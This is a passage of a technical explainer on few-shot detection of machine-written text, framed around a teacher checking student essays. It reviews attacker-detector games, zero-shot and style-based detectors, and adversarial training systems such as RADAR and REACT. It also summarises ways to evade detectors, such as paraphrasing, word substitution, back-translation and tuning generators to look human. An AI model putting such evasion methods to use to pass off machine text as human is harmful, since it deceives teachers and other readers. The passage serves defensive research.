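The Gaussian formula also covers a detector with unlimited genuine samples, for which 1/k is zero. *Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studied this version independently. The attacker has m genuine samples and must return a larger set that a verifier who knows the source exactly can't tell from a real one. For Gaussian sources in d dimensions, he can add about m/√d items, up to a constant factor. With 100 samples in 100 dimensions, that is around 10. This is consistent with the formula above, by which a detector with perfect knowledge is right 63% of the time if he turns 100 samples into 110, and 99% of the time if he turns them into 200.

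Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, later showed that matching the average of the real samples is optimal in their version too. The attacker can add an item once he has about √d samples, although he would need about d to learn the source well. This works because the verifier never sees his original samples. If it did, he would have to learn the source well.

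Copying works even worse when items rarely repeat. In another example from the 2019 paper, most items from the source are unique, so a detector can spot an attacker who pads his set with duplicates.

### Faces and handwriting

To test the game on real data, Mor and colleagues trained an attacker and a detector as rival neural networks in a system called GIM. The attacker got one image of a source and had to produce five, while the detector had its own five images of that source. One dataset contained faces from videos of 6,112 people, 118 of whom appeared only in the test. The other contained handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

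The experiments tested GIM's detector and two existing systems, ArcFace for faces and a Siamese network for characters, against three attackers. The first attacker presented real images of a different person or character, the second repeated its one real image five times, and the third was the trained GIM attacker. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

| Detector | Data | Images of another source | One real image repeated | Trained attacker |
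|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIM | Faces | 0.897 | 0.837 | 0.822 |
| ArcFace | Faces | 0.998 | 0.598 | 0.526 |
| GIM | Characters | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Siamese network | Characters | 0.994 | 0.509 | 0.785 |

The existing systems were nearly perfect at telling one source from another, which they had been trained to do, but performed close to chance against some of the other attacks. A system that only checks whether two pictures show the same person has no basis for rejecting five copies of a genuine picture. GIM's detector also measures how much the images in a batch vary, which lowered its performance on ordinary impostors by about ten percentage points.

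These results support the idea that a detector with five examples can resist an attacker with one, but they don't show how well it would do against the best possible attacker. The attacker tested was only the best one that training found, and it used image generators from 2020. The detector had also learned from nearly 6,000 other people how faces vary, so it didn't rely on its five examples alone.

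### Knowing the generator and knowing the source

In this game, m counts only samples of the genuine source. The attacker may use any method to turn his m samples into fakes, including a million calls to a chatbot. The accuracy of 0.98 in the Gaussian example therefore holds even against an attacker with unlimited queries, provided that the generator has no information about this particular source beyond what both players know about the whole population.

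By querying the generator, the attacker can learn how it writes, but he learns about the genuine source only what the generator has already learned. Suppose the attacker is a student who asks a chatbot for 1,000 essays in the style of a fifteen-year-old. He can then work out very precisely how the chatbot imitates a fifteen-year-old. Another 1,000 essays won't bring that imitation any closer to how his own class writes, though ten essays by his classmates might.

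How much this protects the detector depends on how different the sources are. If all school classes wrote in nearly the same way, an attacker who knew school essays in general would already know most of what distinguishes this class's essays from machine-generated ones. In the Gaussian setting, if the averages of different sources vary around a known centre with variance τ², knowing the population helps in estimating a source's average as much as 1/τ² samples would. At τ² = 0.1, that is ten samples. The detector can use this knowledge as well.

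The generator may also have been trained on text from the source. If the attacker wants to imitate a famous novelist, that novelist's books in the training data belong in m, even if the attacker has never read them.

Studies of literary imitation give some idea of how well models use the samples they get. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had trouble imitating everyday authors' personal styles from a few examples. Newer models do much better. In *Beating the Style Detector*, Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026) measured how much farther a draft's style was from the author's own than two texts by the same author were from each other. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 closed 71 to 75% of that gap. The attacker in the game already makes perfect use of his m samples, so better generators bring real attackers closer to his performance but don't raise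 its limit.

Giving a model many more samples also helps. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared models that were only prompted to imitate an author with models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on the author's books. Readers with training in creative writing tended to dislike prompted texts that a commercial detector scored as machine-written. Stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of that effect before fine-tuning and 1.3% after, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that fine-tuning removes the artificial features instead of hiding them.

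*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 30 living authors, using 583 times as many tokens as prompting did. The outputs were not replays of the original passages, since their word overlap with them was only about 0.16 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning may not depend on the particular author, because further training on any good prose could undo a chatbot's habits. Fine-tuning a model on one author and then having it imitate another would separate the two effects.

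### Where the game fits writing badly

The game assumes a single source with fixed habits, but Schnell pointed out that human writing does not fit this description. If we treat all of humanity as the source anyway, the attacker's m is enormous, because a language model has been trained on far more human text than the attacker will ever need to submit. The game then predicts an accuracy of 0.5.

Real detectors do much better than that on unaltered chatbot text. Binoculars, for example, had near-perfect scores on ChatGPT. The model has the information, but companies don't train chatbots to use it to reproduce the full range of human writing. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* found that each model kept its own recognisable style even while imitating someone else. General-purpose detectors depend on such habits. The habits have little to do with the attacker's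 ignorance of the genuine source, so the game doesn't guarantee that they will last.

The guarantee is stronger when the source is narrow, such as one student or one class, because the attacker may have only a few samples. But a detector that tests whether an essay resembles the class's writing would also reject essays by a new pupil or a parent. The teacher could learn from a rejection that something had changed, which is weaker than evidence that a chatbot wrote the essay.

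When the teacher has a single essay to judge (n = 1), the attacker needs only one genuine sample, so her only protection in the game is the set topic. She could treat the essay as a batch of 40 sentences, but sentences in an essay depend on one another, and the theory assumes independent items. Mor and colleagues leave dependent items as an open problem. Students' writing also changes over a school year, so her samples from September may differ slightly from what the same students write in June.

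The Gaussian case may also mislead about the effect of an author's consistency. In that case consistency makes no difference, because a consistent author is easier for both the attacker and the detector to learn, and the two effects cancel out. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* suggests that consistent authors may be easier to impersonate, whether or not their style is unusual. A possible reason is that real verification systems use their samples less well than the ideal detector does.

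### An attacker who can only edit

An earlier line of work restricts the attacker's actions rather than his knowledge. In *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013), the attacker starts with an item from the wrong source and may distort it by at most a fixed amount per symbol. In image forensics, for example, someone may want to make a photograph appear to come from a different camera without visibly damaging the image.

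The detector in this game looks only at how often each symbol occurs, and its FPR must fall exponentially as items get longer. Under these rules, its best strategy, whatever the attacker does, is to accept an item if the item's symbol frequencies are close enough to those of the genuine training data. This strategy needs no examples from the other source. The attacker's best reply is to bring his item as close to the genuine frequencies as the distortion limit allows. Some sources are so similar to the genuine one that he can always get close enough for the detector to accept the item. Barni and Tondi call the set of these sources the indistinguishability region.

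Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, define the security margin as the largest distortion at which the detector can still make both its error rates fall exponentially. This margin equals the earth mover's distance between the two sources, which is the least total change needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose 60% of the sentences in genuine essays are short, compared with 40% in a chatbot's essays, and changing a sentence from long to short always counts as one unit of distortion. The attacker has to change 20% of the sentences, so the security margin is 0.2. If he is allowed to change fewer, the detector catches him once the text is long enough. When all changes count equally, the earth mover's distance equals the total variation distance (TV).

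Barni and Tondi also consider the case where both players know the genuine source only from training data. The detector must then keep its FPR low for every source that could have produced its training data, so it has to be more lenient. This enlarges the indistinguishability region, which favours the attacker. The region is the same whether the players share their training data or have separate sets, and whether or not the sets are equally long. In the game of Mor and colleagues, both factors decide the outcome. The results differ because Barni and Tondi's training sets grow in proportion to the item under test, so in the limit both players know the source. We therefore can't use this result to predict what happens with 32 essays.

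Mor and colleagues object that generative models have made limits on distortion unrealistic, and that the only restriction worth assuming is on the attacker's information. This is convincing for a student who asks a language model for a new essay, since he has no original to stay close to. A student who wants to keep a particular argument is limited in how much he can change the meaning. But a language model can change most of the words in an essay without changing its argument, so a limit on the number of altered words would greatly underestimate what he can do.

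## Learning a detector from a few dozen examples

The worst-case figures are for a detector that learns from its examples alone. Real detectors start from a pretrained model, so they only have to learn from the teacher's essays which differences in writing separate her students from the chatbot.

The model is usually an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation. RoBERTa-Base, for example, has 125 million parameters and represents a text as 768 numbers. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) describes the standard way to make an encoder into a detector. A small output layer is added to turn the representation into a score, and the whole network is then fine-tuned on labelled human and machine texts.

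A pretrained encoder helps if it places different styles far apart, so that one boundary separates most human texts from most machine texts. It can't make the sources themselves more different, because the representation contains no information that wasn't in the text. The total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine representations is therefore never larger than the TV between the texts.

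### Fine-tuning and contrastive training

A network with 125 million parameters can fit 32 labelled texts perfectly in many ways, some of which depend on topic or length instead of on whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Contrastive training adds a constraint by comparing texts in pairs. It pulls together the representations of two texts if both are human or both are machine-generated, and pushes them apart otherwise. Thirty-two labelled texts provide 496 pairs to compare.

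CoCo and PECOLA, two detectors designed for small training sets, both use contrastive training. *AISPACE at SemEval-2024 task 8* (2024) reports that CoCo also encodes a text's coherence, meaning how its parts connect, as a graph, and uses a modified loss that limits the harm from training examples that are too easy. PECOLA combines contrastive training with changes to selected words in the training texts. Duan and colleagues point out that contrastive losses usually need many informative examples of the opposite class in each training batch. A training set of a few dozen texts may not contain enough of them.

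### Scoring text with a language model

A zero-shot detector needs fewer labels because it reduces each text to a single number. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, relies on a difference in word choice. Generators tend to pick words that a language model considers likely, whereas people pick words for what they want to say. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model that has read the word "President" gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11 as the next word. Fast-DetectGPT compares the word that actually appears at each position with alternatives like these. Its score is

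$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the text under the scoring model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that this log-probability would have if the word at each position were redrawn from the model's predictions given the original preceding words.

Suppose that at each of 100 positions the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three words. A text that uses the most likely word 50 times, the second 30 times and the third 20 times scores 0. A text that uses them 65, 25 and 10 times scores 3.2. Bao and colleagues found that human texts typically score near 0 and machine texts near 3.

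A detector can score text using a different model from the one that wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.989 when Bao and colleagues scored text from each of five open models with that same model, and 0.934 when they scored ChatGPT and GPT-4 text with other models. Fast-DetectGPT is about 340 times faster than its predecessor, DetectGPT, which scored around a hundred altered versions of every text.

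A detector that looked only at how probable a text is would make mistakes that depend on the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will look improbable to a model that hasn't seen the request, and a simple detector will take it for human writing. Binoculars corrects for this with a second language model:

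$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)}{\log \mathrm{X\text{-}PPL}(x)}$$

The numerator is the text's average surprise per token under the first model, where surprise means negative log-probability. The denominator is the average surprise from comparing the two models' predictions at the same positions. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. The capybara passage's surprise was well above the average for human text, but its ratio was 0.73. Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, so it correctly flagged the passage as machine-generated.

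### Results with 32 to 256 examples

Duan and colleagues compared eight existing detectors with their own, REACT, on four datasets. They tested each detector on 2,000 texts from the dataset it had trained on. Humans wrote half of the texts, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The three zero-shot detectors used the labelled texts only to turn their scores into probabilities. One of these, LRR, relies on how highly a language model ranks each word among its predictions. RADAR and GREATER are encoders that also train on texts made to fool them.

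The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three random draws of the training texts. In each dataset column, the first figure is for 32 labelled examples and the second for 256. The last column is the average over all datasets and all four training sizes.

| Detector | DetectRL | OUTFOX | RAID | SemEval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 88 → 89 | 87 → 87 | 84 → 84 | 85 → 85 | 86 |
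| Fast-DetectGPT | 87 → 87 | 80 → 80 | 86 → 86 | 84 → 85 | 85 |
| LRR | 76 → 77 | 79 → 78 | 74 → 75 | 80 → 80 | 77 |
| RoBERTa | 86 → 98 | 88 → 98 | 72 → 91 | 83 → 94 | 88 |
| CoCo | 92 → >99 | 53 → 98 | 53 → 91 | 62 → 95 | 85 |
| PECOLA | 50 → >99 | 56 → 98 | 51 → 76 | 51 → 92 | 74 |
| RADAR | 88 → 99 | 77 → 97 | 57 → 77 | 85 → 91 | 85 |
| GREATER | 90 → >99 | 69 → 98 | 54 → 90 | 74 → 96 | 87 |

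RAID was the hardest dataset for the trained detectors. Fast-DetectGPT, which scores texts with a language model, reached 86% accuracy with 32 labelled texts and did not improve with more. RoBERTa scored 72% with 32 texts and 69% with 64, matched Fast-DetectGPT at 128 and reached 91% at 256. REACT needed 128 texts to overtake Fast-DetectGPT in accuracy. The gap between Fast-DetectGPT and RoBERTa was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where Fast-DetectGPT caught 70% of machine texts and RoBERTa, with 32 examples, caught 25%.

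The trade-off was different on other datasets. On OUTFOX, a collection of essays, RoBERTa was already more accurate than Fast-DetectGPT with 32 examples, and on DetectRL it reached 99% with 64 examples. The teacher can try both kinds of detector because she can run an open language model herself.

Some of the accuracies near 50% are misleading. With 32 examples from DetectRL, PECOLA classified almost every text as human. Yet at the threshold that gave an FPR of 1% on the test texts, it caught 78% of the machine texts. It had learned to give machine texts higher scores, but its default threshold was too high. On RAID, moving the threshold didn't help, and PECOLA caught only 2% of machine texts and CoCo 15%. All the trained detectors made six passes over their examples. With only 32 texts, the more elaborate methods might do better with more passes.

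### The luck of the draw

The teacher has only one set of examples, so how much the results vary from set to set matters to her as much as the average. With 128 examples from OUTFOX, RoBERTa averaged 88% with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points. Two runs at about 93% and one at about 77% would give those figures. With 64 examples from the same dataset, it averaged 91% and varied much less.

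With 64 examples, PECOLA's accuracy on RAID was 50% in all three draws. Duan and colleagues also report its F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated. The mean and spread of that score are consistent only with PECOLA flagging every text in two draws and none in the third.

Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point at most. Its labelled examples determine only two numbers, the slope and position of the curve that converts scores into probabilities, so an unlucky draw can lower its accuracy only slightly. Three draws are too few to measure the variation precisely, but the difference between the two kinds of detector is large.

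### Comparing writing styles

All the trained detectors described above need examples of human writing, and the teacher has few. In *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder to capture style using human writing from elsewhere, Reddit comments by five million people. The contrastive loss pulled together comments the same person had written at different times and pushed apart comments by different people. Because people write about many subjects over the years, the encoder has to learn habits that persist across subjects.

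The encoder can then compare texts without further training. It turns a handful of known machine texts into one representation and the suspect texts into another, and the detector's score is how similar the two are.

Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this with groups of ten passages, each of up to 128 tokens. The task was to find other groups by the same language model among groups by human authors. The passages came from subject areas and language models that the encoder had not seen in training. They measured the area under the curve of TPR against FPR for FPRs up to 1%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The style encoder scored 0.958. An encoder that represents meaning scored 0.716, and the best zero-shot method tested scored 0.775, although they did not test Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars. MAML, which retrains a network on each small set of examples, scored only 0.685, possibly because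 it overfitted them.

This suits the teacher's situation fairly well. The comparison needs only machine examples, and ten passages add up to about the length of a long essay. She still needs genuine essays to set the threshold. Representations of style also tend to pick up topic, a problem that *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) calls well documented. If all her chatbot examples are about the same novel, a genuine essay on that novel may look suspicious because of its subject.

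A model's style can survive training meant to make its text look human. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) trained three open models to prefer outputs that a detector rated as more human, then measured AUROC on Reddit comments.

| Generator | Fast-DetectGPT | Meaning encoder, 100 examples | Style encoder, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
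| Original models | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Tuned against the style detector | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The tuning pushed Fast-DetectGPT below chance but hardly affected the style detector, even when the tuning targeted it. The style detector had an advantage because its 100 examples came from the original version of the model under test. But the meaning encoder had the same examples and did much worse, so the examples alone don't explain the result. Fast-DetectGPT was also weak on these comments before any tuning, so having a language model to score text with isn't always a good substitute for examples.

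Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that tuning a model to look less like a machine doesn't make it write like any particular person. To test this, they built a rewriting model that imitates individual authors, and it evaded every detector they tried when the detector saw only one text at a time. Detection recovered when detectors saw more texts from the same source, and on blogs five were enough. The rewriting model also needs samples of the author's writing, which limit the attacker in the authentication game.

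### Treating human writing as the outlier

Machine examples are easy to generate, so one could train a detector to recognise machine text and treat everything else as human. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, reasoning that human writing is too varied for any sample to represent. They found that the representations of two machine texts were 0.30 apart on average, compared with 0.47 for two human texts.

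One version of their detector uses a method called DeepSVDD. It computes the centre c of the machine texts' representations and trains the encoder φ to reduce their average squared distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \varphi(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

The method trains an encoder with a loss that pulls machine-generated texts towards a centre, and classifies a new text as machine-generated if it lies close enough to that centre. With this loss alone, the encoder could map every text to the centre, including human ones, which would make the detector useless. The full method therefore also trains on human texts, with a contrastive loss that pushes them away.

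The results are good, but they come from large training sets. On a collection with 332,000 training texts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.890 when Zeng and colleagues used an ordinary two-class output. On subject areas left out of training, it scored 0.979, while DeTeCtive, the strongest earlier detector in their comparison, scored 0.765. The comparison with zero-shot detectors is less reliable because the paper gives two AUROCs for Binoculars on the same collection, 0.617 and 0.881.

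Zeng and colleagues also prove that a two-class detector can be almost perfect on its training distribution and still do badly on more varied human writing. The theorem shows only that such a detector exists, not that training will produce it. The paper doesn't show how the one-class approach would do with 32 examples.

This rule appeals to teachers because a student essay in an unusual style would fall outside the machine cluster and be classified as human. But it also misses machine text unlike the training examples. On generators left out of training, the DeepSVDD version's AUROC fell to 0.934.

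### New subjects and new generators

Duan and colleagues also trained detectors on OUTFOX essays and tested them on HC3, a collection of answers to questions by people and by ChatGPT. RoBERTa trained on 256 examples was 98% accurate on OUTFOX and 48% accurate on HC3. CoCo, PECOLA and GREATER averaged about 52% on HC3 over the four training sizes, and only REACT did much better than chance. RADAR's accuracy was 35.4% at every training size, with no variation between draws. That would be a strange result for twelve separately trained detectors, so it deserves little weight. Duan and colleagues left the zero-shot detectors out of this test, so we can't learn from it whether the change would have affected them less.

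Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Baidya and colleagues trained five encoders on 23,000 to 37,000 texts, after matching the lengths of human and machine answers so that the encoders couldn't use length to tell them apart. Every encoder had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts from the dataset it had trained on, and every one did worse on the other dataset. The two datasets differed in both subject matter and generator, so this comparison alone doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

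Image detectors face the same difficulty whenever a company releases a new generator. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) argues that retraining a detector each time isn't feasible. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection*, avoid retraining by learning a space in which similar kinds of image lie close together, so ten images are enough to place an unfamiliar generator. Their detector's average accuracy on GenImage, a standard benchmark, was 11.6% higher than the previous best. *Fleet* (2026) reports accuracies close to 100% from ten examples, well above the detector of Wu and colleagues, but those figures come from a validation set within its own pretraining data, which is an easier test than images from an unseen generator.

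A detector's average detection rate across generators can also overstate the protection it gives. Suppose it catches 95% of the output of nine generators and 30% of the output of a tenth. The average is 88.5%, but an attacker who has tried them all will use the tenth. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021) make this argument about forged faces in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* and conclude that designers should maximise the lowest detection rate instead of the average. To estimate roughly how well a detector will catch unknown attacks, they suggest leaving each known type out of training in turn and taking the lowest resulting detection rate. The teacher could do the same with several chatbots.

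## Adversarial training on generated text alone

The teacher has only the genuine essays her students write, but she can generate as many machine-written ones as she likes with a chatbot. She can also have the chatbot write essays that her detector is likely to miss, and train the detector on those. Adversarial training repeats this process. An attacker looks for texts that the detector gets wrong, the detector trains on them, and the attacker adapts to the new detector.

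Duan and colleagues built REACT, a system that adds only generated text during adversarial training. They start with 32 to 256 labelled texts. Each example they add is a language model's rewrite of one of those texts, and they label it "machine-generated" even if a person wrote the original.

### RADAR, OUTFOX and GREATER

Earlier systems also trained against an attacker, but they started with far more labelled text. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trains a detector against a paraphraser, a language model that rewords machine text. The paraphraser's reward for each rewording is the probability the detector assigns to the text being human-written, and reinforcement learning makes rewordings with high rewards more likely. The detector then trains on human texts, the original machine texts and the rewordings. Hu and colleagues started with 160,000 human documents and produced the machine texts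 by having a generator continue the opening of each one.

RADAR's AUROC, averaged over eight generators and four datasets, was 0.856 on unaltered machine text and 0.857 after GPT-3.5, which was not used in training, paraphrased the text. The best earlier detector on unaltered text scored 0.904 but fell to 0.426 after paraphrasing, which is worse than guessing. In later tests by Perrone and Romano, RADAR's detection rate at an FPR of 1% fell only from 66.8% to 64.6% when a model reworded its own output. Binoculars' rate fell more, but it still detected 83.0% of the reworded texts.

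*OUTFOX* (Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) changes only the examples in the models' prompts, not the models' parameters. Later benchmarks reuse its essays. ChatGPT serves as both the attacker and the detector. The attacker's prompt contains machine essays with the labels that the detector gave them, and the detector's prompt contains ten essays with their true labels. With no attacked essays among those ten, the detector caught 24.8% of the attacker's essays. With three, it caught 69.6%, while the share of human essays that it wrongly flagged rose from 1.2% to 2.8%. The system picks the ten essays by similarity in topic from 14,400 pairs of human and machine essays, so it relies on far more labelled data than a few-shot detector would have.

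The attacked examples helped only when they came from a suitable attack. When Koike and colleagues instead used essays from an ordinary paraphrasing model, the detector caught 20.8% of the OUTFOX attacker's essays, slightly fewer than with no attacked examples.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GREATER, whose attacker changes individual words. A surrogate detector estimates which words most influence the verdict, and the attacker replaces only those. Li and colleagues trained on 8,000 texts and updated the attacker and the detector in the same step. To test whether the updates mattered, they also trained a detector on a fixed set of attacked texts. Paraphrasing then allowed 34.1% of the machine texts that the detector had previously caught to evade it, compared with 3.5% when the attacker and detector were updated together.

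Their tests also show that the protection can be narrow. RADAR, which trains on paraphrases, had an attack success rate of 2.1% under paraphrasing but 41.5% under an attack that disturbed the generator while it was producing text.

| System | How the attacker works | What it learns from the detector | Labelled data at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Rewords text and is retrained on its results | Score | 160,000 human texts and as many machine texts |
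| OUTFOX | Writes new essays after reading labelled ones | Label | 14,400 human essays and as many machine essays |
| GREATER | Replaces selected words | Label and score | 8,000 texts |
| REACT | Rewrites text after reading two examples | Label | 32 to 256 texts |

### A training step in REACT

REACT consists of three models. The detector is RoBERTa-Base, the surrogate is a smaller encoder called ALBERT, and the generator is a version of Llama with three billion parameters. The detector first makes three ordinary passes over the labelled texts. During three more passes, REACT goes through these steps for each labelled text, human or machine:

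1. The surrogate scores every text in a pool, which at first contains only the labelled texts. REACT selects the text that looks most human to the surrogate and the one that looks most machine-like.
2. The generator rewrites the current labelled text, with the first selected text as a style to imitate and the second as a style to avoid.
3. The detector labels the rewrite. This is the attacker's only query for that rewrite.
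4. The surrogate trains on the rewrite with the detector's label, right or wrong, so that it imitates the detector more closely.
5. The detector trains on the original text with its true label and on the rewrite with the label "machine-generated".
6. The rewrite joins the pool.

If the teacher has 64 essays, the three adversarial passes produce 192 rewrites and use 192 detector queries, and the pool grows from 64 texts to 256. The generator's parameters never change, so the attacker improves only by choosing better examples. When a rewrite fools the detector, the surrogate learns to score that kind of text as human, and later steps may imitate the rewrite's style.

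### The two losses

The detector's first loss is for classification. For a labelled text X with true label l, and its rewrite X̃, it is

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log P(l \mid X) - \alpha \log P(\text{machine} \mid \tilde{X}), \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

The loss is small when the detector assigns a high probability to the right label for both texts. The weight α compensates for the number of rewrites. If half of the teacher's 64 essays are human, one pass includes 32 human essays, 32 machine essays and 64 rewrites, so machine examples outnumber human ones by three to one. Counting each rewrite as half an example reduces the ratio to two to one.

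The training therefore still favours the machine label. RADAR's loss gives human and machine texts equal total weight, because it also halves the weight of the original machine texts. The best weight isn't obvious in advance. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, raising RADAR's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 improved AUROC by about 0.03 on both unaltered and paraphrased text.

The second loss compares the detector's internal representations of X and X̃. Their cosine similarity c is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

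$$L_{\text{pair}} = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 0.9 - c) & \text{if } X \text{ is machine-generated} \\ \max(0,\; c - 0.3) & \text{if } X \text{ is human} \end{cases}$$

A machine text and its rewrite have the same label, so the pair loss, L_pair, pulls them together until their similarity reaches 0.9. A human text and its rewrite have different labels, so L_pair pushes them apart until their similarity falls to 0.3. Beyond these margins, L_pair is zero. At a similarity of 0.7, for example, the penalty is 0.2 for a machine text and its rewrite, and 0.4 for a human text and its rewrite. The total loss is L_class + 1.2 L_pair.

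Unlike most contrastive losses, this one needs only one text and its rewrite at a time, which suits a small training set. Pairs that start from a human text may be especially useful because both texts are about the same subject, so a detector that relied on topic would give them the same label and be wrong about one.

### Accuracy and robustness

Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four datasets, using four training set sizes. Its accuracy averaged 93.6%, about five percentage points above plain RoBERTa, the next best. The table shows the results for each dataset, averaged over the four training sizes. TPR and accuracy are for unattacked text.

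| Dataset | REACT's accuracy | REACT's TPR at 1% FPR | Best other TPR at 1% FPR | REACT's mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | 99.7% | >99.9% | 99.0% (RADAR) | 0.4% |
| OUTFOX | 96.9% | 88.1% | 86.6% (CoCo) | 5.1% |
| RAID | 85.9% | 63.1% | 70.0% (Fast-DetectGPT) | 22.9% |
| SemEval | 91.9% | 72.0% | 68.9% (GREATER) | 11.7% |
| All four | 93.6% | 80.8% | 76.3% (GREATER) | 10.0% |

The ASR figures are averages over four attacks: replacing some of the words, paraphrasing the text, translating it into German and back, and having a much larger language model rewrite it to sound human. For each combination of dataset and training size, Duan and colleagues compared REACT with the most robust other detector. Averaged over these combinations, REACT's mean ASR was 3.7 percentage points lower, and its ASR under the most successful attack was 8.2 points lower.

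The improvement was less consistent at a low false-positive rate. On the OUTFOX essays, the closest match to the teacher's problem, REACT was 95.6% accurate with 32 examples and plain RoBERTa 88.2%. But at an FPR of 1% they caught almost the same share of machine essays, 73.6% and 73.0%. REACT's detection rate also varied far more between draws of the training set, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points against 5 for RoBERTa. With 64 examples REACT was clearly better, at 91.3% against 76.0%, but with 128 the two were about equal again. For a teacher with a single small set of essays, the detection rate after adversarial training therefore still depends on which essays are in the set.

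Duan and colleagues trained REACT on OUTFOX essays and tested it on new subject matter in HC3, where the other trained detectors were near chance or below. REACT averaged 86.6%, and it did as well with 32 training essays as with 256, so the improvement more likely came from the rewriting than from the number of labelled texts. Duan and colleagues suggest that varied rewrites make the detector less likely to rely on peculiarities of one dataset. They didn't repeat the test with parts of REACT removed, so it isn't clear which part is responsible.

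### Weak rewrites and strong ones

On the original four datasets, Duan and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed. One version omitted the pair loss. Another omitted the two retrieved examples and only instructed the generator to write like a human.

Plain RoBERTa has no reported ASR on RAID with 32 or 64 examples because its accuracy there was too low for the comparison. The last two columns of the table therefore average only the settings in which all four detectors have an ASR.

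| Detector | Accuracy | Mean ASR as reported | ASR on DetectRL, OUTFOX and SemEval | ASR on RAID, 128 and 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 88.4% | 21.4% | 16.2% | 37.0% |
| REACT without retrieved examples | 91.4% | 23.5% | 9.5% | 61.7% |
| REACT without the pair loss | 91.5% | 20.8% | 9.0% | 34.5% |
| Full REACT | 93.6% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 18.5% |

Training on rewrites made without retrieved examples improved accuracy by three points but did not make the detector more robust overall. The reported mean attack success rates (ASR) are not quite comparable, but leaving out the same two RAID settings for both detectors changes little. The variant's mean ASR is then 22.5%, still slightly above RoBERTa's 21.4%.

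This average combines two opposite effects. Training on even the weaker rewrites cut the ASR by about 40% on three of the datasets, but raised it from 37.0% to 61.7% on RAID. RAID is also the dataset on which trained detectors had the most trouble with unattacked text. A teacher with only a plain instruction could therefore end up with a detector that is more robust or much less robust, and the difference might not show in its accuracy.

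One possible reason is that weak rewrites are too easy to recognise. Baidya and colleagues found that light rewriting by a small language model made machine text easier to detect, because the small model added its own patterns. A detector trained on such rewrites can learn those patterns without learning to recognise more effective rewrites.

Human readers also found REACT's rewrites more convincing. Three undergraduates rated how human each text seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Rewrites made with the retrieved examples averaged 3.56, rewrites made from a plain instruction 2.99, and human texts 3.73. The difference between REACT's rewrites and human writing was not statistically significant, but with only 100 texts of each kind, the test could have missed a real difference.

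The rewrites sound human partly because they add material. In one example from Duan and colleagues, a 19-word description of a video game becomes 93 words of personal enthusiasm. A student answering a set question at a set length has less room to add such material, so his rewrites may not resemble those REACT trained on.

The choice of the two examples also matters. When Duan and colleagues gave the generator one to five pairs of human and machine texts without selecting the most extreme ones, the results were less stable. With four pairs, the ASR on RAID was about 20% after training on 128 texts and nearly 70% after training on 64. Li and colleagues found that GREATER's detector became more robust as they allowed its attacker more queries during training. The ASR under paraphrasing fell from 10.8% at the weakest setting to 3.5% at the strongest.

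### The generator inside the training loop

The finished detector works without a language model, but training it requires running a generator for every rewrite. REACT is therefore few-shot only in the number of texts that someone has to collect and label. With 64 labelled texts, it also trains on 192 generated texts.

The teacher can meet this requirement. Duan and colleagues used an open model on a server with two gaming graphics cards. But she learns nothing more from the rewrites about how her students write, and she still has only her 32 genuine essays to set the threshold.

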